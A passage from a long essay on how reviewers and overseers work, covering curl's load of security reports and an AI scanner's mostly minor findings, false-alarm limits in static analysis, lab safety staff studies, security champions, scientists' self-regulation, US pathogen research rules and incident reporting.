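Better reports did not make the work easier. According to Stenberg's slides, assessing a report takes hours to days, and good reports take longer than bad ones. In his weekly letter of October 24, 2026, he said about ten new reports were arriving each day. If each took four hours, one day's reports would take one person a full working week.

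The project responded by asking people, from October 26, to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where anyone could help to assess and fix them. It kept only high and critical ones private. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, admits that this gives attackers a little more time to exploit the minor flaws, but says that all the key maintainers were overloaded. The maintainers had considered dismissing low-severity reports altogether, but a reporter can appeal within the CVE programme, and somebody else will then list the flaw if curl refuses to.

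The maintainers still asked for more scrutiny. In late October curl joined OSS Scanner, a service from the AI company Anthropic that searches important open-source projects for security flaws. On November 5 it sent curl a single email listing 45 vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
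| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Whether these were good results depends on what counts as a false alarm. The scanner found a real problem in 41 of 45 cases, which would just meet Google's 10% limit on false alarms. But it labeled all 45 as vulnerabilities, and 40 were not, partly because curl had recently raised its bar for a low-severity vulnerability. The suggested fix for the completely wrong finding would have introduced the flaw that the finding described.

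Two weeks later, eleven of the bugs still needed fixing. Many of the problems were ones no user had run into, and Stenberg wrote that it would be reasonable to reconsider taking part if the findings stayed so trivial. He now objected to AI reports because they were unimportant and took time, rather than because they were inaccurate. A lower false-alarm rate would help little with that, but a scanner that ranked its findings well and sent a few at a time might help.

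### Rare and serious faults

A strict limit on false alarms can hide warnings about rare but serious faults. Suppose only one change in 1,000 contains a dangerous security hole, and a tool catches 80% of these holes but wrongly flags 0.5% of safe changes. About 14% of its warnings would be correct, so a reviewer would have to check about seven to find one hole. Google's limit would keep this tool out of code review, although checking seven warnings at an hour each is well worth the time if the hole would let an attacker delete people's accounts.

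Sadowski and colleagues acknowledge that Google's criteria for compiler checks exclude many serious problems. In 2018, its widely used analysis tools were all relatively simple. More sophisticated analysis would have needed expensive infrastructure and far fewer false alarms. Google does keep some noisy checks. It lets individual projects turn on optional ones, and it shows some security and privacy warnings only to specialist teams who are willing to sift through them.

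Facebook uses a tool called Zoncolan to look for security and privacy flaws in the code behind Facebook's website. Distefano and colleagues say the company tolerates more false alarms for these flaws than for others. When Zoncolan is very likely to be right, it comments on the developer's code change. Less certain warnings go to an on-call security engineer, who can block the change, and the rest go onto a list that security engineers can search.

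Over six months, Facebook caught 211 severe flaws during code review and another 122 through the list of warnings unfit for code review. Without that list, the company would have missed more than a third of the severe flaws, or found them later by other means. Facebook knew of about 11 flaws that Zoncolan should have caught but did not. The true number could be higher, since the company could count only flaws that somebody found another way.

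The right limit on false alarms also depends on how hard a fault is to find without help. Facebook kept a check for data races, errors in which two parts of a program use the same memory at the same time, even though developers fixed only about half of what it reported. The developers told the Infer team they valued the reports because such errors are difficult to track down. Amazon's *Long-term static analysis rule quality monitoring using true negatives* points out that developers may ignore a check because it is often wrong or because they cannot act on its advice. A low fix rate is therefore a reason to investigate a check rather than remove it automatically.

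curl found a serious flaw of its own among the minor ones. In October 2026 it fixed an error that could let an attacker run code on someone else's machine, although Stenberg's weekly letter of October 16, 2026 says that this would take "a long series of bad luck". It was only the third flaw since 2021 that the project had rated high, according to *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026), and the maintainers brought the next release forward by a few weeks because of it. In *A UAF turned RCE* (2026) Stenberg praises the report and the working demonstration that came with it. A rule that every report must include such a demonstration would have let this one through, whereas a cap on the number of reports might have kept it out.

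## Reviewers who help with the work

Even a correct bug report creates work for whoever receives it. Some reviewers also take work off the people they check, which can change how those people respond to them. The most detailed evidence here comes from *To Hive or to Hold?* (Huising, 2015), which compares two groups of laboratory safety staff at a large American research university, given the name Eastern. Biosafety officers oversaw work with biological materials such as viruses and toxins, and health physicists, or radiation staff, oversaw work with radioactive materials. Seventy-one laboratories used both kinds of material, so their researchers dealt with both groups.

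### Two groups in the same laboratories

Huising shadowed both groups five days a week for four months and joined in their work, collecting waste, delivering supplies and inspecting laboratories. She then returned several days a month for 22 months. She also did 61 interviews and recorded 95 informal conversations.

The two groups had the same formal duties. They licensed laboratories to use hazardous materials, trained researchers, carried out inspections, and made sure that somebody dealt with waste and accidents. All their members had at least a bachelor's degree, most had a master's, and a few had doctorates. The university let each group decide which tasks to do itself and which to hand to others. The groups' founders, in 1949 and 1977, had chosen differently, and their successors kept to those choices.

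| | Biosafety officers | Radiation staff |
|---|---|---|
| Licences, advice and training | Did this themselves | Did this themselves |
| Inspections | Once a year, by arrangement | At least every two weeks, unannounced |
| Waste | Left to a contractor and the laboratories | Collected it themselves |
| Safety supplies | Left to the laboratories | Delivered them |
| Large spills | Left to a contractor | Cleaned them up |
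| Usual contact | The professor or a designated safety contact | Whoever was working in the laboratory |

A laboratory therefore saw the radiation staff at least 26 times a year and the biosafety officers perhaps once or twice. On these visits, the radiation staff learned things that no research plan mentioned, including which rules researchers followed and which they replaced with their own judgement. One man with 40 years' experience visited a laboratory more often when he noticed tension there, because it could mean that the researchers were close to a discovery or about to publish, which was when people made mistakes.

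The biosafety officers worked hard to understand the science, reading research plans, laboratory web pages and journals, but they knew less about daily laboratory work. A graduate student asked one of them about a common problem, how to dispose of a needle contaminated with both blood and radioactive material, and the officer gave the wrong answer even after several clarifying questions. Another biosafety officer found a six-pack of beer in a laboratory fridge during the holidays and went straight to the professor in charge. Radiation staff who found a coffee cup in the bin would instead talk to the people in the room, and one staff member said, "You balance the small things with the big things".

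The groups also saw their own standing differently. The biosafety officers wanted researchers to treat them as peers and did not seem to notice that researchers didn't. The radiation staff knew that they ranked low. When one of them came to announce new waste rules, a professor told the laboratory that the visitor was there "to tell you about some bullshit".

### How help turned into authority

The radiation staff won what Huising calls relational authority by doing favours, correcting mistakes in person and listening to complaints.

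One of the favours was for a biology department that had asked the safety staff how to relocate several laboratories. The meeting spent 70 minutes on chemical and biological materials. The biosafety officers would not move the materials themselves, did not trust graduate students to do it and did not think professors would supervise them reliably, so the department would have to hire expensive outside technicians. A member of the radiation staff then said his part of the meeting would take less than five minutes. If the laboratories promised to stop using radioactive material two days before the move, his group would check everything for contamination, make sure it was packed, move it and set up the new laboratories. Because he insisted on the two days, his help did not compromise safety. A professor thanked him afterwards and, by the staff member's account, became much more supportive of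 his work.

A biosafety officer handled a similar request differently. The manager of a new research institute needed to know how to set up its laboratories, and the officer spent 90 minutes going through licences, waste containers, signs and training. There were no written instructions. The manager took notes and ended up with a list of 19 tasks that he would have to do himself. The officer's advice may have been entirely correct, but researchers later complained that information about the process was hard to get.

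The radiation staff also got information by doing favours. They lent a professor their own laboratory while builders renovated his, and they moved his refrigerators. In return, he told them things about his department that one staff member called invaluable.

Correcting mistakes in person kept them from escalating. A member of the radiation staff found a contaminated needle in the ordinary rubbish, where it could have stabbed someone. A researcher told him that they had been trained to do this and that the training was confusing. He listened, left her a proper container and told her to move the needles into it. His office retrained the whole laboratory within a week, and no manager heard about the incident.

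The biosafety officers found similar mistakes at their annual inspections and issued formal reprimands. Researchers were confused because the rules for a needle depended on whether it carried chemicals, biological material or both. They took the matter to managers, who assigned the collection of these needles to the radiation staff. The radiation staff agreed in exchange for more people and money.

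Listening mattered most for rules that researchers disliked. Both groups required laboratories to keep their doors closed. One researcher said her group would have to close theirs about 40 times a day, often while carrying chemicals, which made a spill more likely. When a member of the radiation staff found a door open, he let everyone in the room complain and then said, "I know, I know, but it's the rule". The researcher agreed to try. Over the next two days he kept putting his head round the door and waving. His sympathy was believable because the radiation staff had to get their own carts through the same doors.

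### Which complaints reached managers

After an EPA inspection in 1999, Eastern set up a management system under which academic departments were to take over much of both groups' work. This required the groups' staff to write down what they knew, but they avoided it while appearing to cooperate. The new managers lacked the expertise to take over without the staff's help, so the managers used researchers' complaints to learn how each group worked.

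Huising lists 20 complaints about the two groups:

| | Settled in the laboratory | Reached managers |
|---|---|---|
| About radiation staff | 7 | 0 |
| About biosafety officers | 2 | 11 |

Researchers had some of the same grievances against the biosafety officers and the radiation staff, such as slow licensing, unclear rules for needles and closed doors. They called the radiation staff a nuisance and worse, but only among themselves. Managers responded to the complaints about biosafety by making the officers write standard procedures and change some of their rules. Departments could then oversee much of the work without the officers. Unlike the radiation staff, the officers lost control of how they gave advice.

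If complaints about both groups had been equally likely to reach managers, the probability that all 11 would concern the biosafety officers would have been about 1 in 2,000. That calculation assumes the complaints were independent, but they were not. Several concerned biological waste, and managers who had started looking into one biosafety rule may have been more willing to hear about the next. Even so, chance is a poor explanation for so large a difference.

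### Fewer complaints and safer laboratories

A lack of complaints does not show that the radiation staff prevented more accidents. Before the new system, the two groups' different routines had produced no difference in recorded accidents, failures or other problems. Serious accidents may have been too rare to reveal a difference, or annual inspections may have been enough.

The best hint of a safety benefit came from the biosafety group. The waste contractor told a junior biosafety officer when it found needle containers outside a laboratory that had never put one out before. In this way, he discovered several laboratories that were working with pathogens. A senior colleague thought this detective work was unnecessary because the rules already required laboratories to register, but these laboratories had not registered.

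The comparison has other weaknesses. It covers one university, and nobody assigned the two routines at random. Huising argues that the materials posed broadly similar risks, but a Geiger counter can show a researcher that a bench is contaminated, and the biosafety officers may not have had such a quick way to demonstrate a hazard. She also developed her explanation after seeing which complaints had reached managers, by searching her notes for differences between the groups. This is a reasonable way to form a theory, but testing the theory would require another site.

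Eastern also combined frequent visits with practical help. If an inspector had come every two weeks but never carried anything, researchers might have cooperated just as much, or they might have found 26 inspections a year unbearable. A university deciding whether to pay highly trained staff to collect waste would want to know which.

Status probably mattered too. Professors at Eastern had more power than the safety staff, so the staff needed their goodwill. Huising suggests that expertise may be enough to get people with less power to comply silently. Favours would then be less necessary, though those people may be silent only because they are afraid.

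Some complaints also deserved to reach managers. When department staff asked which law required closed doors in laboratories handling moderately risky biological material, the biosafety officers admitted that no specific regulation did. They had based the rule on their own professional judgement, and the university dropped it. The radiation staff also had a door rule, but they coaxed researchers into following it and never had to defend it. Their rule may have had better grounds, but reviewers who are good at calming people down can also keep a bad rule in place.

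### Problems fixed without a record

The radiation staff often corrected mistakes without writing them down. "No one complains, there is no record", a staff member explained, and nobody outside the laboratory knew there had been a problem. Researchers could admit a mistake without embarrassment, which probably made them more willing to admit later mistakes.

It also kept information from everyone else. Suppose a confusing training session leads ten laboratories to throw away needles incorrectly. A visitor who corrects each one fixes ten problems, but the session will keep confusing people. The radiation staff talked to each other about individual laboratories, so they might have noticed such a pattern. Managers, biosafety officers and regulators could not have, and the knowledge would be lost when those staff left. EPA inspectors had objected to much the same thing at Eastern, where they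 found no major violations but nobody could show them the procedures that kept the laboratories compliant.

Closeness therefore helps a reviewer find and fix problems, but it may reduce what other people learn about them. As an invented example, suppose the laboratories have 100 problems:

| | Found | Fixed | Reported outside the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close reviewer | 80 | 72 | 8 |
| Distant reviewer | 30 | 15 | 30 |

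If each report prevents *x* similar problems elsewhere, the close reviewer fixes or prevents 72 + 8*x* problems and the distant one 15 + 30*x*. The distant reviewer does better only if *x* is more than about 2.6. A small spill mostly threatens the people in the room, so fixing it without reporting it may do little harm. But a fault in a training course, or in software that many teams share, could cause the same problem in dozens of places.

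A helpful reviewer may also grow too close to the people under review. The radiation staff knew that if they upset a student, the professor would hear about it at the next laboratory meeting and could make their work difficult. They did favours to build goodwill with researchers, but someone who depends on goodwill has a reason to let a violation pass. Huising describes staff who kept insisting on unpopular rules, which suggests that they had not become lenient. She could see this because she was there with them, but a manager who relied on the records could not have told a tactful reviewer from a lenient one.

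An organisation could try to keep the benefits of both arrangements by dividing the work. Helpers could log each fault without naming the laboratory, and someone with no relationship to protect could inspect a random sample. Researchers might speak less freely if they knew about the log, so this division would need testing. AI companies that let outside evaluators work on site face a similar choice.

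### Influence without authority

Recent accounts by biosafety professionals suggest that many of them still depend on goodwill. Gillum and Vogel (2026), in *Repositioning Biosafety From a Compliance Burden to National Strategic Infrastructure*, draw on a national survey, workshops and a two-day meeting at Arizona State University in March 2026. They report that some officers without formal authority shape decisions because colleagues trust them and find them practical. But this influence is uneven, and it is hard to sustain across an organisation unless the officers also have access to its leaders and a recognised say in decisions.

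Participants in the meeting also said that officers who relied on good relations risked losing influence or a reputation for being helpful when they raised concerns, so they sometimes softened a warning, delayed it or kept it to themselves. This is a serious problem because the person with the most relevant knowledge may say nothing about a risk that nobody else can see.

The same paper also supports frequent contact because formal review concentrates on approvals and inspections, while experiments, equipment and staff change between them, and so do the risks. An officer who visits once a year will miss much of this. The evidence is mostly practitioners' own accounts, in a paper that argues for giving their profession more authority. It does not show how often officers withhold warnings or whether accidents follow.

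Reviewers can stay on good terms with the people they oversee by letting a committee say no. In *The Making of a Biosafety Officer*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, an officer with 28 years' experience recalls learning that the people who could close a laboratory in theory were not always those who could do it in practice. The officer also learned to use the university's biosafety committee so that a decision did not seem to come from one person.

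A committee still depends on what researchers tell it. The officer once managed a review in which a researcher had left part of a plague study off the forms and disclosed it only under questioning. The officer also learned things from menial work that were not on any form. When computer staff at the University of New Hampshire did not want to go through the background checks for a high-security laboratory, the officer learned to reprogram its locks and change their batteries. The officer also learned the building's plumbing, and so knew how to shut off the steam when a pipe burst in the ceiling.

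### Security champions in software teams

Many software companies try to get the benefits of closeness by appointing security champions, developers who represent security within their own team. Because champions help build the software, they are even closer to the work than Eastern's radiation staff were, but they are no more independent than any teammate who reviews a colleague's code.

*An Analysis of the Role of Situated Learning* (Tuladhar, Lende and colleagues, 2021) describes a software team observed by a PhD student who worked at the company as an engineer three days a week for eight months. Management had told the team to take security more seriously and chose a champion to push for it, one of the team's five software engineers, who had a background in security. For three months little changed. The champion and a colleague worked through lists of compliance tasks on their own, and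 he complained that "nothing is being done about it". The team also installed a scanning tool at management's request, but switched it off by default after it stopped engineers from adding their code to the product.

The champion then began to analyse how an attacker might get into the team's own products, and shared the results. He also held meetings in which every engineer scored the risk of each security flaw. Anyone whose score differed had to explain why, and the group talked until it agreed. One engineer tried to save time by adopting everyone else's score, but the lead engineer did not allow it. The champion learned from the meetings too. After more than 18 months on the team, he still did not know every detail of the products, and his solutions did not always fit them.

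Engineers began to raise security problems unprompted and added checks on what users could type into the software. Fixing existing flaws was harder. The team logged 15 security problems apart from the compliance tasks. It approved 8 for fixing and put 6 into a work plan, but set 2 of those aside when customers made urgent requests. After including a few security problems in one plan, the lead engineer suggested adding "some real tickets".

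The team's attitude clearly changed more than its priorities did. The study itself may have contributed to the change in attitude, because the PhD student also had a security background, found one of the first flaws and helped build demonstration attacks. The study had no comparison team. The champion said he had reported some of the flaws before to little interest, which suggests that discussing them together, or seeing an attack work, made a difference.

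Figures from larger groups of companies mostly measure activity. The Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM) scores companies by how many listed security activities they carry out, such as publishing standards or training staff. *Exploring the Shift in Security Responsibility*, by Weir, Migues and Williams, analysed 12 years of BSIMM assessments, covering 211 companies, and looked at 73 activities that central security groups perform. Companies with more security group members and champions combined tended to have adopted more of these activities (*r* = 0.69, with combined size on a logarithmic scale).

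The article says this explains 69% of the variation between companies, but the share explained is *r*², or about 48%. The size of the security group alone gives *r* = 0.56, or about 31%, so counting champions improves the prediction. Part of the improvement is built in, because recruiting and training champions are both on the list of activities. Companies that take security seriously may also hire more specialists, appoint more champions and do more of everything else.

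Later editions of BSIMM show the same pattern. Synopsys, which published the 14th edition, reports that companies with a champions programme scored 25% higher on average. In the 15th, 92% of the top-scoring fifth of companies had champions, compared with fewer than 35% of the bottom fifth, Information Security Buzz reported in February 2025. The companies behind these editions sell security services. Even if the figures are accurate, a company can carry out many security activities and still release software with many vulnerabilities.

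Weir and colleagues found that the typical company had no champions at its latest assessment, and that many companies had created or abandoned a group of champions between assessments. By the 15th edition of Black Duck's *Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM)*, 67 of the 121 companies on its scorecard were creating or expanding such a group.

*Security Incentivization* (2026) tested a different remedy and shows what better evidence might look like, because it measured the code and had a comparison group. It divided 14 student teams (84 students) into two groups, one of which could earn bonus marks by reducing the number of security problems that automatic scanners found relative to the size of their code. The teams offered the bonus had a significantly lower density of problems (*p* = 0.034). Since the scanners determined both the bonus and the result, the students may partly have learned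 to satisfy the scanners.

A company with many teams could test champions in a similar way, by appointing them in a randomly chosen half of its teams and paying outside testers to look for flaws in every team's products. The testers should not know which teams had champions, and the company should count how many of the flaws each team fixed. A champion's own log would be a poor substitute for outside testing, because a team with a good champion might report more flaws simply by looking for them.

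## Which rules scientists follow and which they replace

Scientists judge both safety rules and the people who enforce them. In a single laboratory, they may insist on one rule, ignore another and invent a third. In *Co-Opting Regulation*, Evans and Silbey (2021) attribute these differences to what each rule protects. Evans spent about two and a half days a week for 17 months in a university blood disease and cancer laboratory, where 41 people worked under one professor. She followed scientists through their experiments as a newcomer would and interviewed 30 laboratory members.

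### Four kinds of hazard

Government regulations mostly covered harm to the person doing the work and harm to the building or the environment. The scientists cared about these, but they also worried about contamination that could ruin an experiment and about losing trust in the colleagues who shared their rooms. Several said that bacteria were unlikely to make them sick but could destroy weeks of work.

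Evans and Silbey identified 33 recurring safety practices and recorded which of the four hazards the scientists saw in each:

| How the laboratory treated the practice | Number | Hazards involved | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected of everyone, every time | 15 | All four | Signing the radioactivity logbook |
| Followed case by case | 6 | One to three | Wearing a laboratory coat |
| Developed by scientists where regulations gave no detail | 9 | Two or three | Limiting fumes from phenol |
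| Followed for inspections | 3 | One | Keeping the space below the ceiling clear |

The law requires anyone who uses radioactive material to record it in a logbook. A postdoctoral researcher found a radioactive spill in an oven that he let colleagues use, and nobody had signed the logbook since his own last entry. He emailed the whole laboratory and said he would raise it at the next day's meeting. People who didn't normally wear their radiation badges began to wear them. The culprit eventually came forward, got a lecture from the laboratory's senior scientist, and then went for retraining.

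"Full adoption" here means that colleagues enforced the logbook rule themselves, since somebody had clearly broken it. The logbook exists mainly so that the university and regulators can trace radioactive material, but the scientists wanted it because they could not see radioactivity and had to rely on each other to handle it properly.

They treated laboratory coats differently. Regulations required a coat for most of the work, but experienced scientists wore one only for materials they considered especially dangerous, so colleagues took a coat as a warning and kept their distance. New students who always wore coats heard sarcastic remarks and the standing joke that "Laboratory coats are for when you are cold". One technician's mentor argued that coats hampered quick movements and made spills more likely. The senior scientist did make newcomers wear coats in the most hazardous room, but elsewhere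 the teasing pressured the people who knew least about the dangers to go without one.

The laboratory also added its own rules to the regulations. Official training and inspections took place at most once or twice a year, so anyone who wanted to work with a virus that could infect humans first had to speak to one of two experienced colleagues. The scientists came closer to replacing a regulation when they worked with phenol, which gives off toxic fumes. They were supposed to use a ventilated hood, but the laboratory had only one and also stored hazardous waste in it. A technician therefore added the pure phenol under the hood and did the later steps, with diluted phenol, at her bench. She opened and closed each tube with two fingers to let out as little vapour as possible.

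Fire regulations required 18 inches of clear space between the ceiling and anything on the shelves. Before an inspection, the senior scientist went round with a marked stick and removed whatever was too high. The supplies gradually built up again afterwards. This is nominal compliance, though he also suggested that inspections every three or six months would keep the laboratory tidier.

The split in the table is almost too neat, since the practices expected of everyone were exactly those that involved all four hazards. The method may explain some of this, because the researchers learned about the hazards partly from what the scientists said about their own practices, and people who insist on a rule can usually give several reasons for it. A stronger test would be to ask scientists in more than one laboratory about the hazards before a new rule arrived, and then observe whether they followed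 it.

### Who benefits from a rule

We would expect this pattern if laboratories mostly look after their own interests. Suppose that following a rule takes a laboratory *c* hours of work a year, and that the harm it prevents would be expected to take *a* hours from the laboratory and *b* hours from everyone else. A self-interested laboratory follows the rule if *a* is greater than *c*, but the rule is worth having if *a* + *b* is greater than *c*. For example, the laboratory will drop a rule that takes 10 hours a year and saves it 4 hours and its neighbours 20, even though the rule saves 14 hours overall.

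The main reply to experts who want to choose their own rules is that outside rules are most useful when the people doing the work would not otherwise protect others. Scientists' indifference to a rule is therefore poor evidence against it. Keeping the space below the ceiling clear, for example, does little for anyone's experiment on an ordinary day, but it helps sprinklers reach a fire that could otherwise spread to other laboratories.

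Record-keeping often has the same problem, because laboratory staff do the work and somebody else uses the record. But judging by the logbook, scientists seem to accept records they can use themselves. For example, a university could probably get better chemical inventories if scientists could use them to find chemicals. Some records, however, will never help the people who keep them.

Scientists also ignore some rules because they do not work. At the laboratory Evans studied, people were supposed to wear gloves when they carried cells, but university policy banned gloves in the lifts. The senior scientist asked whether he should wear one glove to hold the cells and press the lift button with his bare hand. Reviewers should fix a rule like this, but enforce a rule that scientists ignore only because its benefits go to other people. To tell the two apart, reviewers need to ask scientists why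 they ignore a rule and then check the answer.

### Tenure, funding and violations

A scientist's standing also affects whether anyone can make them follow a rule. Inspectors at a large research university in the eastern United States recorded 5,057 safety violations in 236 laboratories between 2006 and 2010, ranging from untidiness to mishandled chemical waste. Researchers compared the records with two measures of the standing of the professor in charge: whether they had tenure (a permanent post) and how much research money they controlled.

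Laboratories run by tenured professors had about 2.9 more violations a year than those run by untenured ones (*p* < 0.05), after adjustment for department, number of staff, publications and the professor's background. That is a large difference, since laboratories averaged a little over four violations a year, judging from the records, or somewhat more if inspectors missed some laboratories in some years. Professors with more funding also had more violations. Doubling the funding went with about half an extra violation a year, if the researchers used natural logarithms, as is usual.

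The same inspection team used the same form throughout, so a change of inspectors cannot explain the result. But better-funded laboratories may have more equipment and hazardous materials, and so more ways to break a rule, and the researchers did not adjust for this. When they compared each laboratory with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between laboratories, violations still tended to rise with funding, but the evidence was weaker (*p* < 0.10).

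According to the researchers, this happens because powerful professors concentrate on their research and pay little attention to lower-status staff. In 105 interviews, safety staff described professors who denied that a rule mattered, disputed the findings, or delegated the repairs to students and technicians without checking the result. One professor let the same problems recur for several years because he did not think they were important. He improved somewhat after a departmental safety committee stepped in. These are the safety staff's accounts, and the professors might have described the disputes differently.

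Threats could work. When a laboratory repeatedly failed inspections, the third letter threatened to close it and to notify any federal agency that funded it. According to the staff, professors always responded to that letter, although the university had never closed a laboratory for safety violations. Practical help also worked in at least one case. A department head who had repeatedly skipped the annual online training finished it when a safety coordinator sat beside him for two hours. He learned some things about chemical waste and suggested better ways to handle biological waste.

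### The fatal fire at UCLA

On December 29, 2008, Sheri Sangji, a 23-year-old technician at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), was transferring a chemical that catches fire in air. It spilled from her syringe and set her sweater alight. She was not wearing a laboratory coat, and she died of her burns 18 days later.

Two months earlier, university safety staff had told Patrick Harran, the professor in charge, that people in his laboratory were not wearing the coats the law required. They left him to fix the problem and did not come back to check, and nobody fixed it. Harran had the authority to insist on coats, but the daily work was done by Sangji, who did not run the laboratory. In *The Clash of Professional Autonomy and Regulatory Compliance*, a Russell Sage Foundation interview about her research, Silbey says that universities routinely delegate work without a formal way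 to make sure it gets done.

The case also shows a weakness in letting experts decide when to wear lab coats. An experienced chemist may know which tasks are dangerous, but a technician who copies the chemist's habits may not. The person harmed was inside the laboratory, so "outsiders" in the argument above should include junior staff who bear risks that their seniors choose.

Prosecutors brought felony charges against Harran and the university, in the first criminal case over an accident in an academic laboratory. In 2012 they dropped the charges against the university after it agreed to stricter safety measures in its laboratories. In 2014 Harran avoided trial by accepting a deal that included community service and a payment to a burn centre. Comparing injury reports from before and after the case would be an unreliable way to measure its effect, because a prosecution may make people both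 more careful and less willing to report accidents.

Harran's scientific reputation seems to have survived the case. In 2015 the American Association for the Advancement of Science listed him among its nominees for fellow, an honour members give their peers. It dropped the nomination only after Sangji's family objected.

### Chemists who inspect themselves

One way to make experts care about a rule is to let them help write it. Silbey (2019), in *Why do laws need to be practical?*, describes how the chemistry department did this at Eastern, the university whose two safety offices Huising compared. A 1990 standard from the US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, required laboratories to have a safety plan and an officer responsible for it, but let them decide most of what the plan contained. Professors, students and administrators in the chemistry department wrote the rules together. A professor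 and a graduate student then inspected every research group twice a year without warning.

The professor who led the effort thought people would cooperate more if they had helped make the rules and understood the reasons for them. He said researchers had previously mocked and ignored orders such as a ban on shorts. The new system won national recognition. Other departments at Eastern worked under the same standard, but most of their plans went unused, so permission to write their own rules was clearly not enough. The chemists also checked whether people followed the rules.

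When the EPA later required a university-wide system, the chemists and biologists wanted opposite things:

| | Chemists | Biologists |
|---|---|---|
| View of safety rules | Part of doing chemistry | An outside demand on research time |
| Safety coordinator | A member of the department | Someone with the central administration's authority |
| Training | Their own | From the central safety office |
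| Inspection form | Their own | The university's standard form |

The biologists' preference is a useful warning about self-regulation, because they doubted that a department employee could tell a senior professor that a laboratory was dangerous. Some of their laboratories were models of safety, but others had some of the worst records in the EPA's inspection. The university eventually gave each department its own coordinator and a partner in the central safety office. The chemists refused to use the standard form for about six months, although the university had adapted it from theirs. They finally agreed to let central staff join one of their two inspections each year.

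The university's lawyer thought the chemists' system was effective and that their resistance was mainly an organisational problem, but Silbey does not compare accident rates before and after the chemists wrote their rules. Chemists also had a much longer history of working with dangerous materials, and many of their students went on to companies with strict safety rules. It is therefore unclear whether writing the rules made them care about safety or whether they wrote good rules because they already cared. The trial in which Vietnamese firms commented on draft regulations is better evidence that participation itself can change behaviour.

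### Asilomar and the bird flu pause

The best-known attempt by scientists to write rules for their own field took place in 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. Biologists had recently learned to make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms. This alarmed the public, and researchers had paused some of the work. At Asilomar, the scientists agreed on ways to handle the material safely and keep it from spreading. According to Silbey, the US Centers for Disease Control and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) adopted the resulting hazard scale, and universities built the protections into their laboratories.

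Critics objected that the scientists had regulated themselves, and Senator Edward Kennedy complained that they were making public policy in private. The meeting concentrated on accidents and largely left aside biological weapons and the genetic modification of people, which were harder to solve with better laboratories. As in the broader pattern, the scientists dealt most fully with the hazards they understood and could control. Still, the protections were partly for the public, and the scientists accepted limits on valuable research before any known accident had forced them to.

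Researchers paused again after a dispute over bird flu. In 2011 scientists announced that they had made a form of the H5N1 virus that could pass between mammals. Yandell recounts in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the pause was voluntary and that the US government published new policies a month after the work resumed. Scientists can clearly restrain themselves for the sake of outsiders, but a voluntary pause binds only those who agree to it, and they decide when it ends.

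### US rules on dangerous pathogens

Most of the potential harm from an escaped pandemic virus would fall on people outside the laboratory, so the case for outside rules is especially strong for this research. In May 2024 the US government announced that more pathogen studies would need special review. *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (University of Nebraska Medical Center, 2024) reports that the rules were narrower than a proposal from the year before. Universities had prepared for the rules to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, the White House issued an executive order to revise or replace them within 120 days, but the replacement took more than 14 months.

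The order also told agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a pathogen more dangerous. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) says that researchers had used "subjective interpretation" of earlier policies to evade oversight. A government can see evasion in what Evans and Silbey describe as expert judgement. The government's worry is more persuasive for research on a pandemic virus than for rules about laboratory coats, because one scientist's mistake with the virus could harm millions of people.

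The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported that some researchers welcomed tighter rules in 2025 but thought the order was vague and might stop useful, low-risk studies. One of them, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, had long called for more oversight of this research, so his concerns are harder to dismiss as self-interest than those of scientists who only wanted to keep their grants.

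The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, came out in July 2026. It bans federal funding for experiments that are likely to produce any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a pathogen spread more easily, changing which species it infects, and recreating an extinct pathogen. The policy relies on people's judgment of the risk, while earlier policies relied on lists.

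The researcher still judges a proposed experiment first, and must state in writing whether it meets or might meet the definition. If it does or might, the researcher and a committee of at least five experts at the institution weigh its risks and benefits. If an agency is considering funding the proposal, an independent government body then reviews it, within 90 days if possible. The body's members must have no conflicts of interest, and each year it may audit up to 25% of the statements that an experiment is not risky.

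Researchers who break the rules can lose their federal funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. In the deterrence model, a penalty that large can deter violations even when an audit is fairly unlikely. But the same penalty can apply to researchers who fail to recognise that their work has become dangerous. Researchers who are unsure therefore have a reason to declare a harmless experiment risky, which adds to the reviewers' queue, or to avoid the subject.

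Scientists raised similar concerns. In the Society of Environmental Journalists' news digest *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), Lipsitch said that agencies could apply the policy too loosely or too strictly. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought the government meant to discourage infectious disease research in general. The American Society for Microbiology said the ban would leave the country less able to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer told CIDRAP, in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, that the government should fund safer facilities and training instead.

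The complaint about breadth has some support. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, says that 40 projects paused in 2025 would stay paused under the new policy. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Although a tuberculosis experiment that created a drug-resistant strain could be very dangerous, these pauses suggest that officials should look at what each experiment would do rather than which microbe it uses.

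The policy gave agencies until mid-November 2026 to issue guidance to research institutions, and institutions until mid-January 2027 to set up their committees. Agencies are to work with "relevant stakeholders", so scientists could help write the guidance. They could contribute examples of experiments that should pass or fail, while people with no stake in the grants decide the doubtful cases.

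## Fair treatment and fear of blame

The US pathogen policy depends on researchers to declare their own risky experiments, and most oversight depends at least partly on what builders are willing to tell reviewers. A builder who finds a fault, especially one they caused, can report it and risk blame, or fix it without telling anyone.

When staff correct a mistake without recording it, as the radiation staff did at Eastern, others can't learn from it. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit high ground on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided crashing on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. According to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by an official at Denmark's aviation regulator, the crash led to the first US system for reporting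 such incidents.

Nobody knows how many incidents go unreported, but an official at Eurocontrol, the European air traffic agency, told FlightGlobal that there were probably more than ten for every incident an air traffic controller reported.

### When silence pays

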